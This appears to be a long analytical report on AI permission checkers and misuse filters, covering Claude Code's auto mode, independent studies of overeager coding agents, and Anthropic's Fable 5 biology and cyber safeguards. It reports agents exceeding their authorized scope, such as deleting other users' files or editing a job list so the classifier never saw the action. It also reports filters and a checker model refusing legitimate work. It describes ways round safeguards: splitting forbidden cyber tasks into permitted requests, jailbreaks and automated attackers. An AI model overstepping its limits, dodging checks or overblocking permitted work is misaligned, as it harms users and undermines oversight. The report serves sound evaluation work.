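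According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes that information to the classifier. But the classifier still doesn't see tool results, which causes some false blocks. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name came from an earlier command's output, and the new command refers to it only through a variable, the classifier can't determine which folder would be deleted. It blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

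### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
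| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes most of the false blocks but lets more bad actions through. Suppose that 10 calls in 10,000 are overeager. The quick check alone would stop about nine of them and block about 850 acceptable calls. With the reasoning check added, auto mode would stop about eight and block about 40 acceptable calls. By the test from the first section, and ignoring running costs, the quick check alone is justified only if the average bad action does at least about 90 times as much damage as a false block. For the two checks together, the threshold is about five times as much damage.

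The 17% amounts to about nine missed actions out of 52, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 52 cases also exclude any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has approved something, but hasn't mentioned a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

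Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate much better than running with no checks, and arguably worse than careful manual review. Its later study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), examined how careful manual review is in practice. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

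Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the total to just 943. Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

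This is good evidence that routine clicking offers little protection. It is weaker evidence about an engineer reviewing changes to her own system, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to judge than a force-push that the user may or may not have wanted. The comparison covers only bad commands, so it doesn't show how many acceptable ones auto mode would have blocked.

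Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. It included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyze their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

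These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and most sessions are never flagged. The users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more severe accidents even if auto mode prevented none. Anthropic also sells the product, chose the sessions and set the grading scales. The tester study is better evidence because the testers and the classifier received the same commands.

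### Deliberately vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests that left the user's limits unclear. The agent had to cancel old computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. Some requests named a single job, while others asked for "the stale jobs" across a range of ticket numbers. For each request, they fixed a reference answer that identified the only objects the agent could change, based on the ticket, owner and environment.

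The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each with the reference answer, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| | Bad actions let through | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
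| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits expose a gap in the allowlist. In this test, the list of running jobs was a file in the project folder, where the agent can edit freely. When the agent couldn't find the command for canceling a job, it sometimes deleted the job's entry from the list, which canceled the job without going through the classifier. The agent did this because the file was the nearest available tool, not to evade the check. The same thing could happen in any project that keeps a live system's settings in its files.

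The classifier also did badly on the actions it checked. It blocked 30% of the bad ones and 32% of the acceptable ones, so a block was almost no help in telling whether an action was wrong. It responded to risk instead. Between tasks in low-impact and high-impact environments, the share of acceptable actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. It also caught broad deletions more often than precise ones aimed at somebody else's branch.

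Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

### Three products on the same tasks

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether only Claude Code had this problem and whether a better model would solve it. They gave the same 128 requests to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own permission checker. They also used 244 banking and Slack tasks that contained prompt injections, for a total of 1,116 runs.

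A logging layer between each agent and its checker recorded every proposed action and the verdict. A program, not a model, then labeled an action out of scope if it named any target that the reference answer did not permit. The injection tasks produced no out-of-scope actions, so they measure only false blocks.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked, injection tasks |
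|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 13% |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank the checkers. It does show that all three had trouble distinguishing authorized actions from out-of-scope ones. The checkers for Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of authorized actions than of out-of-scope ones. The difference in block rates was not statistically significant for any of the three products.

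When the request named its target, Claude Code and Codex took no out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. The broadest requests led to out-of-scope actions 31% of the time in Claude Code and Qwen Code, and 75% of the time in Codex.

Yang and colleagues then sent the recorded actions to stronger checker models, without running the actions again. Misses in Codex rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, and misses in Qwen Code rose from 25 to 26 out of 35 with a larger Qwen model. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5.

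The whole improvement in that last result came from automatic blocks. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests to carry out the reasoning check, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker returns no verdict. These blocks also stopped legitimate work, raising false blocks from 23 to 134 on 224 authorized actions from the injection tasks.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found a similarly misleading result when they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to review operations such as refunds and deployments. When the model had to write a structured review, none of 80 forbidden operations got through, but the software blocked 58 of them because it couldn't get a usable decision from the model's answer. Only 10 of 80 permitted operations went ahead. After Jing and colleagues forced the answers into a valid format, the reviewer still stopped every forbidden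 operation, and 71 of the permitted ones went ahead. A checker can therefore have a low miss rate because it fails to give usable answers, and this failure shows up only in the permitted operations it blocks.

Yang and colleagues tested whether checkers needed more information by building a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker and running it with nine models in ten settings. In each setting, the model judged the 143 out-of-scope actions from all three products and a sample of 84 authorized ones. The share of out-of-scope actions missed ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated out-of-scope from authorized actions missed 29% of the former and blocked 30% of the latter.

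Adding the tool outputs, which auto mode withholds, did not reduce misses overall. The average miss rate rose from 58% to 62%, and was 59% when the checkers also received each target's current owner and status. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. Knowing that a job belongs to someone else does little to help a checker if the user never said to leave other people's jobs alone.

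### Rules that nobody had stated

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved the action. When Yang and colleagues added the ownership rule to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

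They added a statement of the authorization scope to every request. It specified the environment the agent could work in, the owner whose objects it could change, and usually the part of the software those objects belonged to. For example, it might permit deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the login component, without listing the files. The checkers then judged the recorded actions again.

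| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These miss rates cover all 143 actions, split into 24, 84 and 35 by product, although the paper's abstract attributes them to the 132 that broke unstated rules. Claude Code's drop from 67% to 8%, for instance, is from 16 misses to 2 out of 24. The starting rates differ from those in the earlier table because the checkers judged the actions again, and their verdicts vary from run to run. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The range for Codex comes from two runs.

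Misses and false blocks fell together because the missing rule had been causing both. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel the stale jobs for a range of tickets, and two jobs match, one belonging to the user and one shared with the team. The reference answer permits canceling only the user's own job. Without the ownership rule, the checker has no basis for treating the two commands differently. A cautious checker blocks both, making one false block, while a lenient checker approves both, making one miss. A stronger model can better guess what people usually mean, but it can't recover a rule the user never stated.

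These results are close to a best case because Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the same reference answers that defined the errors. The statements were therefore complete and correct, but statements written by users often won't be. Nobody has yet tested how well the checkers work when the statements are incomplete or wrong.

Even with complete scope statements, checkers missed some errors. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier query. In the common procedure, checkers that had the scope statement missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Across all tasks, the scope statement cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the outputs cut it to 2%. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs therefore does more harm to error detection when the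 user's limits are clear. It may still be the right choice, because Yang and colleagues did not test checkers on inputs that contained hostile text.

The checker in Codex had a different weakness. It rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In nearly all of those approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Approving an action for those reasons is sensible when the request is vague, but these requests stated the limit on what the agent could do.

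Scope statements helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the statements included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Under the original requests, 13 tasks in Claude Code, 54 in Codex and 24 in Qwen Code had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons. An accident filter would have had no out-of-scope actions to catch in these runs and could only have added false blocks.

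Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found the same effect with the permission checks turned off. They gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they included a paragraph on what the user consented to. It overreached in 17.1% of the runs without the paragraph and in none of the runs with it. Qu and colleagues regard such a paragraph as a flaw in a test, because it lets the agent check its actions against a list instead of working out the limits itself. That objection is fair for a test, but a user who wants to protect her files has no reason to make the agent guess the limits.

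However, the user may not know what instructions to write. In one test task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents in the comparison deleted that file. A user who remembered that the file mattered could have told the agent to keep it, but she would probably have moved it already.

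### Why the results differ so much

Anthropic reports a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, while the independent tests found false-block rates of 10% to 37% and miss rates of 54% to 93%. Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things.

The 10,000 calls from Anthropic's employees presumably consisted mostly of routine steps, such as running tests, that a checker has little reason to block, whereas in the vague tasks even the authorized actions delete, cancel or restart something. A person had refused or flagged each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, so somebody could recognize that they were wrong. The commands in the tester study were even more obviously wrong. By contrast, what counted as wrong in the vague tasks depended on a reference answer, which usually relied on a rule that neither the agent nor the checker had received.

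Anthropic's standard treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized, so Anthropic's classifier should still have blocked many of these actions, even without a stated rule. But if it had applied the standard consistently, it would also have blocked many authorized actions in the same tasks, because the agent had chosen those targets too. How often a user will see errors like these depends largely on how vague that user's instructions are.

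### Writing the limits down

A user can state limits once instead of repeating them in every request. If a user tells Claude Code not to push changes until she has reviewed them, the classifier blocks pushes it would normally allow, even if the agent judges that the review has happened. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

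Missing permissions cause false blocks, just as missing prohibitions cause misses. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to it. It blocks uploads to the company's own cloud storage because nothing identifies that storage as the company's. Anthropic says repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. Users can supply it in ordinary sentences, as if describing the company's systems to a new engineer.

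The checker's rules can also be too vague. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 models that return a probability for each rule instead of writing an answer. Each proposed action was checked against 23 rules for hazards such as permanently deleting data. When each rule was a single sentence, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 89.3% of the hazards but wrongly flagged 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). A single rule set off a false alarm in only about 2.5% of the cases where it didn't apply, but these errors added up because every action was checked against all 23 rules.

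Beno then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. Jev's recall rose to 98.2%, and it flagged only 12 of the harmless actions (4.8%). The added limits mattered more than the wording, because Jev and two other strong models kept most of the gain when Beno rewrote the examples as ordinary paragraphs. Beno develops a commercial product of this kind, and language models wrote both the test cases and their labels. But the improvement also appeared in scenarios written after the first round of tests, where Jev's false alarms fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions.

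## Why do misuse filters block harmless requests?

A user can reduce a permission checker's false blocks by stating what the agent may do. This helps much less with a misuse filter, because someone with bad intentions can write a reassuring explanation as easily as anyone else. The developer therefore has to decide how much harmless work to block in order to stop a few people who may be lying. Anthropic faced this decision in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost every question about biology. It has since loosened them several times.

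### Harmless work that looks harmful

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medical research that resembles dangerous work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Such work is *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Computer security has the same problem, since programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it.

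A better classifier solves only part of this problem, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type exactly the same question.

People who want harmful help also take advantage of the overlap by disguising their requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version, describes about 74 hours of attacks on the model's cybersecurity filters by Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to test them. In ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that the rules permitted, such as explanations and small utilities. The filters blocked the requests that stated the real objective. Six of the sessions produced no working attack, and in the other four the testers needed a second, weaker model to finish the attack. To stop those four, Anthropic would have had to block some of the permitted requests, which honest programmers make every day.

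The third cause is the size of the possible harm. The first section's test for a whole filter can be adapted to a single request. If *p* is the probability that answering it leads to serious misuse, and *H* and *C* are again the harm and the cost of a false block, blocking is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For small *p*, this means blocking whenever *p* is greater than about *C*/*H*. If a misuse would do ten million times as much damage as a false block, the filter should block anything with more than a one in ten million chance of leading to that misuse. By this arithmetic, the blocks would be right even though nearly everything the filter blocked would be harmless.

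Nobody can measure *p* or *H* for a biological weapon, and a large enough *H* would justify blocking everything. It helps to count only the harm that the answer adds to what a person could do anyway, which Anthropic calls uplift. If a search engine or a weaker model would give the same help, *H* is small even if the subject is frightening. Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. It judged that the model underlying the later Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

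### The safety margin

Anthropic responds to these pressures with a *safety margin*. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains it with a diagram that arranges cybersecurity requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The filter blocks clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which may be for defense. The margin is a further band of blocked requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful.

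A classifier's scores for dual-use work and ordinary work overlap, so a boundary drawn at the edge of the ambiguous group would miss many dual-use requests. Attackers can also disguise their requests to make them score as more harmless. If a single miss could be catastrophic, the developer has a reason to move the boundary far enough to catch these requests too, which also blocks honest users with similar requests.

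The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior. If the margin is wide, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter probably unlocks something harmless, and the attacker needs a much better one to reach anything dangerous. Counting false blocks doesn't measure this benefit.

Different sources may count different blocks as false positives. In its biology post, Anthropic includes blocks in the safety margin. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude those blocks because they are deliberate. A virologist whose research falls under the dual-use rule also gets no help from Fable, but neither definition counts that as an error. Someone comparing figures from different announcements needs to know which blocks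 each figure includes.

### Fable 5 from June to November

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters for a small group of security partners. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). When a classifier detected one of these subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified.

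Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer felt sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced groups and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use such shells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would go to the older model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

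Anthropic's launch announcement says the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi, 2026) puts it at roughly 5% of a user's queries, but the share of queries was probably lower, because a session can contain many queries. Anthropic's figure isn't a false-block rate, since it includes correct blocks. It is also an average across all users. A lawyer might never have triggered the safeguards, while a biology student would have triggered them in almost every session.

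Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got help with software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said that in its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

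Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If Anthropic's tests were right, the stricter classifier prevented little harm directly, since other models offered the same help. Its main benefit may have been helping to end the dispute that had taken Fable 5 off the market, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

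Some users thought the returning model had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking group soon traced this to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The model itself had not changed.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. Over several weeks, it had consulted internal and external experts and rewritten the classifier's constitution, the list of rules that separates allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The change was meant to help people trying to understand symptoms or lab results, students, and health professionals doing clinical work. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular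 design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, kept the same biology safeguards but changed the rule for cybersecurity. It allowed anyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked searches of compiled programs, which contain only machine instructions, because attackers often lack the source code and have to work from the compiled version. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Overall, Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, according to MacRumors (2026).

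paddo points out that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command-line environment. Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, so the difference comes from the safeguards.

Fable 5.1 itself caused few false blocks. Anthropic tested it without the extra filters on benign prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages. Anthropic reports that it refused none of them when programmers accessed it directly and 0.34% on claude.ai, where the product's instructions made it more cautious. The prompts came from 16 general policy areas, so the results don't show how the model would treat specialized research. But they suggest that the filters cause most of Fable's over-refusal.

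Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the biology percentages can be combined, 100 fallbacks at the June launch would have become about 15 in August and 9 in November. This estimate is rough because people may have changed what they asked once the filter became less strict. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, as well as security work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems.

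### Better detection or a looser rule

Blocks can fall because the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the developer narrowed the safety margin or began allowing something it used to forbid. Suppose a cybersecurity filter blocks 100 requests in a day. Thirty ask the model to find flaws in source code, ten ask for help with an attack, and sixty are ordinary debugging. The old rule forbids the first two groups, so the other 60 blocks are false.

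| | Total blocks | False blocks by the old rule | False blocks by the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Rule changed, same detection | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Detection improved, same rule | 60 | 20 | 50 |

In the second row, the developer has allowed searches in source code, and total blocks fall by 30%. The classifier is no better at recognizing debugging and blocks it as often as before, but false blocks appear to fall from 90 to 60 if the developer judges both versions by the new rule. In the last row, the rule is unchanged, but the classifier makes only 20 mistakes on debugging and still blocks everything the rule forbids.

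Allowing more requests can be an improvement, such as for a programmer who wants to find her own bugs. But it also introduces a risk that the old rule excluded, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the classifier can tell users apart.

Fable 5.1 seems to have involved both kinds of change. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from earlier models and had a language model pick out sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to an incident. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, though more than the less capable Opus 5. These tasks were presumably acceptable under both the old and new policies, which suggests that detection improved, but Anthropic also gives the revised policy part of the credit. The policy could have helped if the old filter had blocked some patching because it looked like a search for vulnerabilities. Allowing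 such searches would then have removed the reason to block patching that resembled them.

The August biology update is easier to interpret because Anthropic continued to forbid dual-use research. Anthropic narrowed the margin and says the classifier became better at recognizing subtle differences. A narrower margin without better detection would let more bad requests through, so readers need a miss rate to judge the 85% figure. Anthropic didn't give one, and said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

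The evidence on misses has been uneven throughout:

| Release | Reported change in blocks | Reported evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Triggered in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
| Stricter cyber filter, July | More routine coding flagged, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked |
| Biology update, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |
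| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cyber false positives | Tests of recall and of resistance to attack |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer blocks | A statement that the safeguards are as robust as before |

A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. The absence of one is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that get through. The UK's AI Security Institute had also made progress toward one during a short test before the June launch.

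The best evidence is for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic reported both misses and false blocks for the same classifiers. The classifiers reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests, which is reassuring but means that the test can't detect a small decline between versions. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could query the model up to 400 times per task and try a different approach after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used its own automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

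Claude Sonnet 5 shows why filters shouldn't be judged by their block rates alone. Anthropic included it for comparison in a test of requests to find vulnerabilities, and its filters failed to catch all of the forbidden searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. A user who never made such requests would have noticed only that Sonnet 5's filters rarely blocked them.

### Filters that block very little

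Misuse filters can be much less disruptive than Fable 5's. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a constitution for questions about weapons, mostly chemical ones in their tests, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. On real traffic, the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

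*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 successor whose WildChat result appears in the first section, reduced both computing and refusals. It runs a lightweight first check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. The system used a fortieth of the computing of a baseline that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. By comparison, auto mode's permission checker blocks 0.4% of acceptable tool calls. The system also went through over 1,700 hours of attack testing, so its low refusal rate did not come from letting everything through.

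Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has a similar design. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system combines the two results. Anthropic says it modeled this approach on its constitutional classifiers.

Fable 5 probably blocked so much more because of the scope of its rules, since the method doesn't explain the difference. Few ordinary users come close to the boundary of a filter for a narrow set of weapons questions, because it leaves nearly all of biology alone. A filter that covers most of biology, with a wide margin around it, blocks students and doctors by design. The refusal rates can't be compared exactly, because Anthropic counted sessions for Fable 5 and the papers report refusals on traffic. The rates still show that a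 filter can have a low false-block rate when the forbidden area is small, but not that the same method could cover all dual-use biology at that rate.

### Whether the blocking was worth it

Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with broad filters because waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, while a broad one let people in other fields use it at once. Blocked users also got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. thezvi calls the filters overeager but accepts this reasoning, because the practical alternative was for users to get Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time.

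That argument is strongest for people whose work rarely involves the blocked subjects. For biologists and security engineers, Fable 5 was little better than what they already had, and sometimes worse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocking became a running joke, and one observer said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

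*Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on Developpez.com, reports that security researchers found that simple tasks such as analyzing code set off filters that seemed to react to keywords. Some considered this reason enough not to use the model. Their complaint is hard to dismiss, because a defender who can't examine code is less able to fix the flaws that the filter is supposed to keep from attackers. Anthropic later decided to allow searches in source code, largely conceding the point.

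Clinicians and students feature less prominently in the public complaints, but Anthropic's description of the August update implies that the original filter often blocked both. A doctor asking about a lab result or a pupil revising cell biology could be blocked to guard against a threat that their questions had almost nothing to do with. If the new filter misses no more misuse than the old one did, most of those blocks were avoidable in principle, although Anthropic could not have known in June exactly which requests to block.

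The argument from delay also weakens with time. It justifies a crude filter at launch, when the alternative is no release, but not keeping that filter once the developer can build a better one. For dual-use work, where better detection has limits, Anthropic now checks the person as well as the request. Its verification programs give approved life scientists and security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. A hospital laboratory can apply for this access, but a student with one unusual question about viruses probably won't.

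## How should false blocks and missed errors be measured?

A hospital laboratory deciding whether to apply for fewer restrictions would want to know how much of its ordinary work a filter blocks. Published figures rarely show this, because developers count different things as errors. A tester must first decide whether to label the request, the output or both.

### Labeling the output as well as the request

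What a block means depends on both:

| | Acceptable output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Benign request | A block is false | A block is right, and is what an accident filter is for |
| Harmful request | Depends on the filter's purpose | A block is right, and is what a misuse filter is for |

A tester who labels only requests can't distinguish between the two cells in the top row. If a picnic prompt produces a suggestive picture and the filter blocks it, the tester records an over-refusal, even though the user would have wanted the picture blocked.

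Suppose an accident filter checks 100,000 outputs, all from benign requests. The model errs on 1% of them, and the filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-block rate.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable outputs | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,890 blocks, 990 are false, slightly more than half. A tester who labeled only the requests would report an over-refusal rate of 1.89%, almost twice the actual false-block rate. The tester would also give a worse filter a better score. If recall fell to 45%, the filter would stop only 450 errors, but the reported over-refusal rate would drop to 1.44%.

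Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, came close to measuring both cells of the top row. They gave five image systems benign prompts that look risky, and had three other models vote on whether each picture was harmful. The filter on Stable Diffusion 3.5 blocked 2.0% of the prompts, and the system produced harmful pictures for 10.8%. The share of harmful pictures was highest, at 22%, for prompts involving copyrighted material. A perfect output filter would have blocked all the harmful pictures, but a tester who looked only at the prompts would have judged the filter overcautious for doing so. Everyday prompts presumably produce harmful pictures less often.

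The bottom row presents a different problem. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures, 77.0% of the prompts produced acceptable ones. OpenAI counts another 21.9% as unsafe pictures that it blocked and 1.09% as unsafe pictures that got through. But the blocked group includes every prompt that the safety layers stopped, so stopping a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture counts as a success. That may be reasonable for a misuse filter, whose developer has little reason to serve an attacker, but it makes the figures useless for estimating false blocks.

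Recall can also mislead, because it depends on the errors the model produces. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, its filters caught 96.1% of bad pictures in the standard mode and 87.5% in a mode where the model reasons first. But the share of all pictures that were bad and got through was nearly the same, 0.87% and 0.84%, because the reasoning mode produced fewer bad pictures.

### Choosing the threshold

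The previous section's test for blocking a request also gives the best threshold for a filter that scores outputs. Let *p* now be the probability that an output is bad, with *C* and *H* as before. Blocking is cheaper on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, and solving for *p* gives the rule:

block when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false block, the filter should block anything with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being bad. If a miss is only twice as harmful, the threshold rises to 33%. If a miss deletes an inbox and does 500 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.2%. When *H* is very large, the threshold is approximately *C*/*H*, the rule from the previous section.

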